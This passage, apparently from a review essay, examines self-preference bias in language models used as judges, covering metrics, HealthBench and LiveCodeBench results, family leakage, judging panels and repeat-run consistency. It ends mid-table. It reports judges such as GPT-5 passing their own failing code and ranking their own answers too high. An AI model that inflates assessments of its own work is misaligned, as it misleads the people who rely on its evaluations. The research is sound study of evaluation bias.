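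More importantly, nobody rated the quality of the summaries, so a model that preferred its own may have been right. As indirect evidence against this, the researchers point out that two models' rates of preferring their own text added up to more than 100%. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summary to GPT-3.5's in 80% of pairs, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own in 40%. If they agreed about quality, the rates would add up to 100%. They add up to 120%, so in at least 20% of pairs each model prefers its own. The models therefore disagree in a way that favours their own text, but we can't tell which of them is wrong. They could also have different tastes, since a model that likes short summaries will probably write short ones.

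### Preferring predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. They measured predictability with perplexity. For a text of N words or word pieces x₁ to x_N, this is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each piece after reading the ones before it. If the model typically gives the next piece a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. Lower values mean more predictable text, and a model's own text usually has a low perplexity for that model.

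The researchers used conversations from Chatbot Arena, where users had voted for one of two answers. Most of the six open models they tested as judges chose predictable answers more often than the users did. This preference was about as strong when the judge had written neither answer, which suggests that authorship itself mattered little.

However, the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference in their data. They later found the same preference for predictable text in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, but those models judged only other models' answers. In one GPT-4 example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed ten, while GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see physical objects. People preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer, perhaps because it had learned to favour such disclaimers.

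Using a judge from another developer solves the problem if judges favour text they recognise as their own. If they favour predictable text instead, the new judge will still favour any candidate whose prose is predictable to it, and may mark down a fresh image such as "unkempt afternoon".

### Separating bias from quality

Wataoka and colleagues did use human votes to allow for quality. Their measure of bias is

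P(judge picks its own | people prefer its own) − P(judge picks the other | people prefer the other).

GPT-4 agreed with people on 94.5% of the pairs in which they preferred GPT-4's answer, but on only 42.5% of those in which they preferred the other answer. Its bias, the difference between these two rates, was 0.52, the highest of eight judges.

An impartial judge can get a similar result if the votes are noisy. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 95% of pairs, and the judge and the voter each identify the better answer 90% of the time, independently of each other and regardless of who wrote it. The judge will agree with 89.5% of the votes for GPT-4's answer but only 35.7% of the votes against it, a measured bias of 0.54, because about two thirds of the votes against GPT-4 would be mistakes. GPT-4 may well have been biased, but this measure can't establish that for a model whose answers are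 usually better.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, instead compare the judge's verdicts with those of an independent "gold" judge. Suppose that model A judges its own answers against model B's. Let δ be the true difference in quality and b the judge's bias toward itself. In the Bradley-Terry model, A picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), while an impartial judge would pick it with probability σ(δ). The DBG score is the average difference:

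DBG = E[σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)].

The gold verdicts combined those of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In one comparison, they gave Qwen2.5-72B's answers a win rate of 54.5% against Llama-3.1-70B's. Qwen gave its own answers 52.3%, and Llama gave them 50.0%. Measured against the gold verdicts, Qwen had, if anything, underrated its own answers, although a comparison with Llama's verdicts alone would suggest self-preference.

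DBG scores are hard to compare between judges, because the same bias changes the win rate more in a close contest than in a lopsided one. A bias of 0.4 raises A's win rate by about 10 percentage points in an even contest, but by less than 2 points in one that A would win 95% of the time without the bias.

A weak judge can also appear to favour its own text. A judge that picks at random gives its own answers half the wins, so if the gold judges gave those answers only 5%, its DBG score would be 45 points with no self-preference. Against Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7 points, while the 14-billion-parameter version had 2.1. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger judges are less biased, but the smaller model's high score could also come from near-random choices.

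The gold verdicts agreed with people on only 74 of 100 pairs, a kappa of about 0.43 given each side's win rates. In these verdicts, any taste that the three gold judges share also counts as quality.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human scores as the reference and separate several influences with a regression. For each score that judge j gives, they fit

judge's score = α + δ_j + β_j S + γ_j (own text) + λ (same family) + η + ε.

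S is the average human score for the same text. The term δ_j (unrelated to δ above) captures the judge's severity, which separates leniency from bias. The slope β_j is how much the judge's score rises as the human score rises, and γ_j is the bonus the judge gives its own text. The λ term is the bonus for text by related models, which the GPT and Claude judges also favoured. The remaining terms are a constant (α), an adjustment for the quality being rated (η) and random error (ε). In a simplified example with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25, a text with a human score of 0.5 gets 0.40 from the judge if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

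Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained people rated each answer on six qualities, such as completeness and conciseness. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower scores. The biases were small, but the models' average scores were also close together, mostly between 0.90 and 1.0. A bias of around 0.02 was as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

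Noisy human scores are a problem here too, because the regression then adjusts for only part of any real difference in quality. If a judge's own texts are better by Δ, and r is the reliability of the human scores among texts with the same source, the regression adds β(1 − r)Δ to the estimated bias. With β = 1, r = 0.6 and Δ = 0.05, it adds 0.02, as large as the biases Spiliopoulou and colleagues found. The human raters' average Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.28, so this is a serious possibility. The researchers acknowledge that variable human ratings can inflate their estimates. They repeated the analysis with other models' scores as the reference and got similar results, which is reassuring unless those models favour the same kinds of text as the judge.

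They also left out highly subjective prompts, such as requests for a joke, so their estimates are weak evidence of how models judge tone. If a judge scores ornate prose higher than people do and also writes ornate prose, the regression will count the difference as self-preference, even if authorship has no effect on its scores.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, removes severity by having every judge rank the same list. For each answer, it calculates

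Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the author's own model.

The bias score is the average rank that other judges give an answer minus the rank its own model gives it. If the other judges rank an answer third on average and its own model ranks it first, the score is 2. If every judge ranks it first, the score is 0. A judge's leniency doesn't affect the score, because lenient and strict judges assign the same set of ranks. However, the score can't show a positive bias for an answer that the other judges already rank first.

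### Twenty judges compared

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) compared only answers of roughly equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 general prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points.

Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders. The researchers counted how often each judge chose its own answer in both orders. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the judge chose a designated answer in both orders when other models had written the two answers. They also tested whether each judge could recognise the better answer when the scores were at least 2.5 points apart. The table shows eight of the judges.

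| Judge | Chose its own answer both times | Baseline | Self-preference (points) | Recognised the clearly better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 | 87% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 | 81% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 47.6% | 35.2% | +12.4 | 85% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 51.0% | 41.5% | +9.5 | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.8% | 10.5% | −9.7 | 55% |
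| Kimi-Dev-72B | 12.5% | 24.2% | −11.7 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 84% |

Eight of the 20 judges significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. LongCat, the most biased toward its own answers, was also the best at recognising the clearly better answer. A model's bias had no clear relationship with the average quality of its answers.

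Yang and colleagues conclude that advanced capabilities are often uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated, with low self-preference. The lack of correlation is well supported, but the claim of a negative correlation rests mainly on examples such as LongCat. Across all 20 models, the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.17 between self-preference and success at recognising the better answer, which could easily be chance with so few models.

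The baseline also doesn't correct for a judge's general preference for some style, though the researchers say it does. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the designated one, so the baseline is about half the share of pairs in which the judge makes the same choice when the answers are swapped. It therefore allows for indecision and position bias. But a judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would choose its own more often, while its baseline would stay the same.

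Some of the other results are doubtful. GLM-4.5-Air made the same choice consistently in about 83% of the baseline pairs but identified the clearly better answer only 52% of the time, which is strange for a judge that isn't choosing at random. The figures by task type also contradict each other. Gemma-3-27B's bias for text generation is −0.12 in one table and +0.117 in another, so the study can't be used to tell whether creative tasks make self-preference worse.

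The results still matter for the common advice to use the strongest model as the judge. A judge has to be capable enough to tell good text from bad, and seven of the 20 fell below the researchers' threshold of 80%. Above that threshold, capability didn't predict whether a judge scored its own text fairly. Someone testing the strongest available model would do better with a capable judge from another developer, even a slightly weaker one. This can also keep the candidate's scores from being too low, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 would apparently have underrated its own answers. The study doesn't show whether GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro would be fair, because they set the quality scores and weren't among the judges tested.

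If no other judge is available, changing the prompt may help a little. The researchers had four biased judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took each judge's majority choice as its verdict. This cut self-preference by 31.5% on average. LongCat's fell by 69.9%, so the other three must have improved much less on average. Asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

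### Scoring story ideas under false labels

Style is hard to control for because every text has one. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by having models choose sentences instead of writing them. In their August 2026 experiment, ten models chose from a list of 200 story constraints, which were one-sentence descriptions of an event, character, setting or style. Each model did this 30 times, picking 20 constraints each time.

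The same ten models then rated all 300 sets from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how well the elements depended on one another, and whether the story seemed worth telling. They weren't told which model had made each set. A simple classifier could still identify the model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores, but other judges liked some of those sets too. Kimi K2.6 rated its own sets 1.09 points above the rest, and nearly every judge ranked them among the best. The researchers therefore fitted the model

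score = β₀ + β_S (own set) + judge + selector + set,

where the last three terms allow for each judge's severity, the quality of each model's selections and the individual set. The self-preference coefficient β_S was +0.18 with all ten judges. It fell to 0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06, when they left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3.

The effect depended on these two judges, but there was a good reason to drop them. On every criterion, at least 81% of their scores fell on two neighbouring values. Such a judge will give its own sets the usual score even when they are worse than average, and the statistical model will count the missing penalty as self-preference. The coin-tossing judge causes the same problem for the DBG score. The regression in *Play Favorites* is less prone to it because it gives each judge its own slope for quality.

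The finding that self-preference disappeared applies to the average judge. The researchers also ran a version of the analysis that kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them. They found no significant self-preference on average, but the effect's standard deviation across judges was 0.41 to 0.63 points. With that much variation among only ten judges, the analysis could easily have missed an average effect of 0.2 points. Some judges could also have favoured their own sets by half a point while others marked theirs down by as much.

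For the second experiment, the researchers paired one of a judge's own sets with another model's set that the judge had scored almost equally. The judge scored each set again, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false. The table shows the results for six of the judges, averaged over the four criteria.

| Judge | Own sets minus others, no label | Change with "own" label | Change with "another model" label |
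|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 |

All ten judges scored sets higher under the "own" label than under the other label, by 0.43 points on average. The real source made no difference, partly because the pairs consisted of sets that the judge had already scored alike. Panickssery and colleagues found limited evidence of the same effect in 2024. When they swapped the labels on summaries from one of their two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled as their own.

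Labels also affected longer texts. Chae and colleagues had the models write 90 research proposals, rewrote them all in a uniform style, and repeated the label test. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. It raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered those for feasibility, so it did not simply make the judges more lenient.

These results are a strong reason to remove all signs of authorship before judging. They also count against having a model grade a passage in the same conversation in which it wrote it, where the authorship is obvious without a label. They are weaker evidence against the predictability explanation. The judges didn't favour their own sets, which the researchers argue should have been the most familiar to them, but the judges hadn't written any of the sentences, so the experiment removed the predictable wording that Wataoka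 and colleagues were concerned with. A judge reading full passages might still favour its own prose without a label. The study also had no human ratings, so it can't show which judges agreed most with readers.

### Whether rankings survive the bias

Ranking models may not require an unbiased judge. A bias changes a ranking only if it is larger than the gap between two models, and random errors largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) offers good evidence of this. It used five benchmarks with known right answers, including school mathematics and graduate-level science. A judge that couldn't see the answer key compared pairs of answers, and a Bradley-Terry model turned its choices into a ranking of 10 to 27 candidate models.

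The judge was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. On four of the five benchmarks, its ranking disagreed with the ranking by accuracy on only 6% to 9% of model pairs. On the fifth, a test of obscure facts, the judge answered 4.9% of the questions correctly itself, but its ranking still put 80% of the pairs in the right order. When it instead marked each answer right or wrong, the resulting ranking put only 62% of the pairs in the right order.

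These rankings were accurate without any correction for bias, even though the candidates included OpenAI models. When Remeli and Hardt corrected for the judge favouring answers from its own model family, and for length and formatting, the rankings barely changed. This is more impressive because in almost 58% of the comparisons both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to choose based on something other than correctness.

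The correction is weaker evidence than the uncorrected rankings. It seems to use one judge's verdicts at a time, and each candidate belongs to only one family. If so, the data can't separate a bonus for OpenAI models from greater ability, because raising the bonus and lowering those models' ability scores by the same amount leaves the predicted verdicts unchanged. An analysis that combined judges from several families could separate the two.

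There are also reasons to doubt that the result carries over to tone or metaphor. Remeli and Hardt restrict their conclusions to questions with right answers, and in one of their experiments correctness apparently outweighed a superficial cue whenever the judge could use correctness to choose between two answers. The cue was repetition, which some models produced when they failed to stop after answering. When the researchers added repetition to the first of two answers that were both right or both wrong, the chance that the judge chose that answer fell from 65% to 29%. When exactly one answer was right, the same change had no clear effect.

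The superficial cue also happened to be useful, since models that repeated themselves tended to be less accurate. Two workshop passages have no correct answer to outweigh such cues, and the cues may favour the worse passage. The judge in Surge AI's example rewarded piled-up metaphors that expert readers disliked. If the judge's own model writes like that, its bias towards metaphors and its bias towards its own text would skew the ranking in the same direction, and more comparisons wouldn't cancel the error.

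A judge can also rank models well overall and still favour one of them. Among 12 models there are 66 pairs, so moving one model up two places changes the order of only 3% of them. Someone comparing the judge's own model with a single rival cares about just one pair. Remeli and Hardt kept only models whose accuracy differed by at least one percentage point, which removed some of the closest comparisons. Adding the close models back on one benchmark lowered the agreement only slightly, but the top models in creative writing may be even closer.

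On open-ended prompts, correcting the judges has made a larger difference. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten models judge one another's answers and calculated Elo ratings from each judge's choices. The judges' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below to 56% above the average rating the other judges gave them. The researchers trained a small network to adjust how much each comparison changed the ratings, based partly on how closely the two answers resembled the judge's own. With this adjustment, the judges' average correlation with human rankings on 100 prompts rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

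This gain may not come entirely from removing self-preference. The network learned to pull every judge toward the group average, which also reduces quirks unrelated to authorship. Zhang and colleagues point out that the method could reinforce a bias that most of the judges share, such as favouring long answers.

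## Self-preference under a fixed rubric in HealthBench

A detailed rubric leaves less room for a judge's preferences to affect the score. For example, whether an answer "tells the user to go to the hospital if unconscious" doesn't depend on who wrote it. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) uses criteria like this to score answers in 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, and a judge model marks each one as met or not met. Most criteria add points to an answer's score, but some describe faults, such as "Is overly verbose", and subtract points. The judge doesn't see how many points a criterion is worth.

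Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether fixed rubric criteria stop judges from favouring their own answers. The criteria did so for some judges, but GPT-5 still gave itself several extra points on HealthBench.

### Passing criteria that an answer fails

The researchers looked at one kind of error, in which a judge marks a criterion as met although the answer fails it. For criteria that describe a fault, the equivalent error is to overlook the fault. Let O(J, G) be the share of model G's failures that judge J wrongly passes. The measure of self-preference is

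R = O(J, J) / (average of O(J, G) over models G from other families).

If R is 2, the judge misses its own failures twice as often as other models' failures. Leniency alone leaves R at 1, because a judge that is lenient toward every model has a higher miss rate both for its own failures and for those of other models.

Pombal and colleagues used twelve models as both candidates and judges. They started with two benchmarks on which a program can check which criteria an answer failed. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and the researchers turned each of 5,685 software tests into a pass-or-fail criterion.

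On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly so. GPT-5 had the highest, 1.47, based on just 7 wrongly passed criteria out of 32. The differences were much larger on LiveCodeBench. The table shows six of the judges, with HealthBench for comparison.

| Judge | LiveCodeBench: own failures passed | Others' failures passed | R | HealthBench: own failures passed | Others' failures passed | R |
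|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 8.4% | 8.4% | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 3.1% | 3.3% | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.9% | 9.0% | 1.54 | 56.1% | 48.4% | 1.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 10.2% | 9.1% | 1.12 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct, yet it missed more than a third of its own failures. This is partly because a strong model's coding mistakes are harder to spot. But even on tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 passed its own failures 5.45 times as often as Claude's.

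This could happen without favouritism. If GPT-5 misinterprets a problem when it writes the code, it will probably misinterpret the problem again as the judge and accept the wrong code. Another model's code may fail the same test because of a mistake that GPT-5 can detect. GPT-5 shouldn't be the only judge of its own code, whether or not favouritism is the cause.

The study also provides evidence about the two explanations from the previous section, recognition and predictability. Nine open models judged their own code more leniently when they identified it as theirs (R = 1.88) than when they didn't (0.72). R was still 1.48 in a comparison of only the most predictable outputs, so predictability doesn't seem to explain the effect. The recognition result is hard to interpret, because a judge may be more likely to identify code as its own when it has already judged the code correct.

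### The effect on HealthBench scores

No program can check HealthBench answers, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judge models as the correct verdict. A "wrong" pass means only that the judge disagreed with the majority. By this measure, six of the twelve judges clearly favoured their own answers and four clearly judged them more harshly.

One of the five voters was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and its vote could hide bias in OpenAI's models. When the researchers excluded voters from the judge's own model family, gpt-oss-120b's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67. The other ratios hardly changed.

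Both Llama models were harder on their own answers, with ratios of 0.71 and 0.80. The ratios were almost the same, at 0.71 and 0.82, in a comparison with models of similar quality, so the harshness doesn't seem to be explained by their answers being the weakest of the twelve and their failures being easier to see. The same comparison moved Claude Haiku 4.5 from 0.90 to 1.13 and Qwen3 235B from 1.12 to 0.95, so for judges with ratios near 1, the direction of the bias depends on the comparison. The Llama exception is limited to HealthBench, since both models favoured their own code.

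To find the effect on final scores, the researchers subtracted the majority-vote score for each candidate from the judge's score, then subtracted the judge's average difference to remove its general leniency. On a 100-point scale, Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 points too many, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 too many and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave itself 1.5 too many. Five of the twelve judges gave themselves slightly too few.

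GPT-5's extra points wouldn't have changed which model came first, because it led the next model by about 8 points on the majority-vote scores. They could easily change the order of models with closer scores. Some of the 4.6 points may also be deserved, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored GPT-5 above the majority, by 1.9 points.

### Which criteria make it worse

Pombal and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to 211,872 verdicts on failed criteria from 400 conversations. The regression estimates how much more a property of the criterion raises the odds of a wrong pass when the judge marks its own answer than when it marks other answers.

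| Property of the criterion | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Topic: communication | 6.53 | 1.1 to 38 |
| Topic: emergency referrals | 2.15 | 1.2 to 3.9 |
| Topic: global health | 2.14 | 1.1 to 4.1 |
| Topic: complex responses | 1.51 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Penalises a fault | 1.08 | 1.01 to 1.16 |
| Longer wording | 0.98 | 0.94 to 1.01 |

Suppose a judge wrongly passes 10% of failures, both in its own responses and in those of other models. If the rate for other models stays at 10% on emergency criteria, an odds ratio of 2.15 raises the rate for the judge's own responses to 19%. The estimate for communication criteria is the largest but the least certain. Criteria that penalise a fault make self-preference only slightly worse, and longer criteria make no clear difference.

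The researchers describe the affected topics as subjective, but self-preference apparently depended more on the topic of the conversation than on the subjectivity of the criterion. In the regression, criteria about the quality of communication showed no more self-preference than those about accuracy, which is reassuring for anyone scoring tone. The approximation used to fit the model also makes all these intervals somewhat too narrow.

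Pombal and colleagues also found that dropping criteria on which judges often disagreed reduced self-preference on IFEval. Checking for such disagreement is an easy way to find criteria that need rewording, but dropping the disputed criteria on a subjective task could remove the ones that matter most.

### A second medical study

*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, whose Answer Rank Bias appeared in the previous section, tested newer models on different medical questions. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family, answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked in practice. Each model then judged all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written which. It scored them from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked them from best to worst.

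On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight judges did this to some degree. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, 2.94 places. It ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7. In another test with 200 simulated consultations, the average bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

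Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so some judges may have been right about their own work. They can't all have been right, because the places from first to eighth add up to 36, but the average places the eight judges gave themselves add up to only about 27.5.

The results for the two Qwen models are less convincing. Other judges ranked their answers close to last, so almost any ranking error would move them up. A judge that ranked at random would place its own answer at 4.5 on average, which for the weaker Qwen model would look like a bias of 2.5 places. Its measured bias was 0.32 places. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were near the middle of the other judges' rankings, so random errors can't explain its result.

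Removing the five criteria made little difference to the bias, which then averaged 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. The researchers conclude that rubric design does not effectively control self-preference. That conclusion is too strong, because the judges could ignore their own rubric scores when they ranked the answers. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did but ranked them 2.22 places higher.

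Hiding the models' names didn't prevent the bias, and revealing them reduced it by 0.09 places. Chae and colleagues, by contrast, found that judges raised their scores for story ideas labelled as their own. The results may differ because the medical study labelled answers with model names, and a model may be unable to identify which name is its own.

Both studies found the strongest bias in a GPT model. Claude was close to neutral on HealthBench, but in the other study it ranked its own medical answers 0.65 to 0.97 places too high. The studies used different versions of the models, but the format probably matters too, since ranking requires a judge to compare its own answer directly with others. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found significantly more self-preference when judges compared two answers than when they marked individual criteria. Separate yes/no criteria therefore seem to reduce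 self-preference, but not enough to make it safe for a model to grade its own answers.

### How different the judge must be

A judge from the same model family as the writer is not independent. On HealthBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed failures by gpt-oss-120b, which is from its own family, 1.37 times as often as failures by models from other families. On LiveCodeBench, it did so 11.9 times as often. In the medical study, judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, although this figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answer.

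A model family can also include models from different companies. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models write and score captions for 4,500 images. After adjusting for each judge's severity and each candidate's quality, they found that all 12 favoured their own captions. Four of the models, from different developers, were built on Qwen language models, and they favoured one another in 9 of 12 cases. This is suggestive, but if each case were equally likely to go either way, at least 9 of 12 would still occur about 7% of the time. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other, and the researchers couldn't tell why because the training data are secret.

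One possible route is training on another model's answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained copies of two small models on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. These "teachers" then judged pairs of their "students". For each student, the researchers calculated

(W_own − W_avg) / W_avg,

where W_own is the win rate from its own teacher and W_avg is the average of the win rates from the two teachers involved. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the score is 20%. The table shows averages for GPT-4o and Gemini with different judges.

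| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| That model had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Close relative, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Older relative, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo for GPT-4o | 2.8% |

The older related models may look fairer than they are, because a weak judge that often picks at random gives every student about half the wins, which keeps the score low.

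GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no bias against each other's students, with scores of −0.1% and 1.7%. All the large scores came from pairs that included Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may favor the same kind of answer. If so, replacing one with the other as judge would do little to help a candidate that writes differently.

The teachers couldn't reliably recognise their students' answers, so the bias probably comes from style. When Li and colleagues used another model to remove stylistic habits from the answers, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. In a separate test against human labels, paraphrasing didn't help, but adjusting the scores with a held-out sample cut the measured bias from 17.8 to 7.3. Leakage was greater for subjective questions, such as writing tasks, than for mathematics. Since developers rarely publish their training data, a researcher usually can't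 tell whether a candidate has learned from the judge.

Even models with no known connection can share mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures this with κ_p, a version of Cohen's kappa for multiple-choice answers. Chance agreement is how often two models would give the same answer by chance, given their accuracy. If two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3 ≈ 0.65. If they agree on 80% of questions, κ_p is about 0.42. The full version also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

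Nine judge models then marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions without seeing the answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, compared with 67% for Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate.

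We would expect this if a judge accepts any answer that matches its own wrong belief, as GPT-5 may have done with its code. Tone has no answer key, but judges with similar tastes could cause the same problem. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even across developers. Choosing another company's model as the judge may therefore provide less independence than it once did.

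### When the best judge is a candidate

A researcher who wants to test the strongest models, including the one that would make the best judge, has three main options.

The simplest fix is to use one outside judge from a model family that isn't in the test. The same judge then scores every candidate, so differences in severity between judges can't change the ranking. But a much weaker judge can introduce more error than self-preference does. On HealthBench, Gemma 3 27B's score for GPT-5 was 7.5 points below the majority vote, while GPT-5's score for itself was 4.6 points above it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was off by only 1.9 points.

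Another option is to use several candidates as judges and bar each from scoring itself. No study here tests this directly, but the medical results indicate its likely effect. Averaging each model's rank over only the other seven judges moves GPT-5.6 Sol from 4.30 to about 4.67, which drops it from fourth to fifth, behind Claude Sonnet 5. Those seven judges still include GPT-5.6 Terra, which is from the same family, so barring the whole family would be safer.

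This method can create a new bias when it uses scores instead of ranks. Suppose three equally good models deserve 60 points each. As judges, A takes off 5 points, B is accurate and C adds 5. If each model's average excludes the score it gave itself, A gets 62.5, B gets 60 and C gets 57.5. The strictest judge comes first because its own low score is left out of its average. The researcher can avoid this by estimating each judge's severity from answers that the other judges also scored, then correcting for it.

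The remaining option is a panel in which every judge scores everything. On LiveCodeBench, a majority vote of five judges reduced the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20.15 to 4.18. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so other judges must also have passed many of its failures. On IFEval, none of the reductions was statistically significant. Pombal and colleagues attribute the panel's benefit to accurate judges and, to a lesser extent, a mix of model families. But the regression they cite predicts the average self-preference of the panel's members, not of the panel itself, and it associates higher judge accuracy with more self-preference.

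Koyama and colleagues got a better result with a weighted panel of five models. GPT-4o favoured its own captions by 1.08 standard deviations when it judged alone, while the panel favoured them by only 0.23. The panel's correlation with human ratings was about the same as GPT-4o's on one dataset (0.564 against 0.561) and slightly lower on another (0.590 against 0.615). However, the researchers needed about 26,000 human-rated captions to set the weights, and a panel can't correct a mistake that most of its members share.

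Whichever option the researcher chooses, a sample of human ratings can show how much bias remains. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people's expectations affect their opinion of a model, included such a sample. Participants used one of six GPT or Claude models to produce an image, a job application message and some funny acronyms. GPT-5, one of the six, scored the results from 1 to 5, and three people rated 54 submissions per task with the same rubric.

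GPT-5 scored work made with GPT models 0.33 points higher than people did, and work made with Claude models 0.15 points higher. Its scores also correlated less with people's scores for the GPT work (0.18) than for the Claude work (0.48). The GPT family's lead was 0.29 points in GPT-5's scores and 0.12 in people's.

The difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but this doesn't show that GPT-5 was fair. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.02 to 0.38 points, so the bias could be zero or twice the estimate. Any bias made no difference to the main results, because the researchers had balanced the two families across experimental conditions. Someone using the same scores to choose between GPT and Claude would need about four times as many human ratings to halve the interval's width.

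## Repeating the judgment and measuring a judge's consistency

Even a judge from an unrelated model family may score the same text differently from one run to the next. Repeating the judgment shows how often this happens, but there are three ways to repeat it, and they measure different things.

| What the researcher repeats | What stays the same | What the variation measures |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the same text | Text, brief, rubric wording | The judge's own randomness |
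| Generating a new text for the same brief | Brief, rubric wording | Variation in the candidate's writing, plus the judge's randomness |
| Judging the same text with a reworded rubric | Text, brief | The judge's sensitivity to wording, plus its randomness |

Suppose the judge gives the workshop passage 2 out of 5, then gives two new passages for the same brief 3 and 4. If it scores the first passage twice more and gives it a 2 both times, most of the spread probably comes from the writing. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that a test-retest correlation combines everything that changed between two occasions into one number. Someone who generates new passages and rewords the rubric at the same time can't tell which change moved the scores.

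### Three judges and three runs

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open models judge the same items three times with the same prompt and settings. In one task, SummaC, the judge decides whether a summary is factually consistent with its article. In another, the judge picks the better of two MT-Bench conversations or calls a tie. The table shows how well each judge agreed with itself, measured with Krippendorff's alpha.

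| Judge | SummaC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 |
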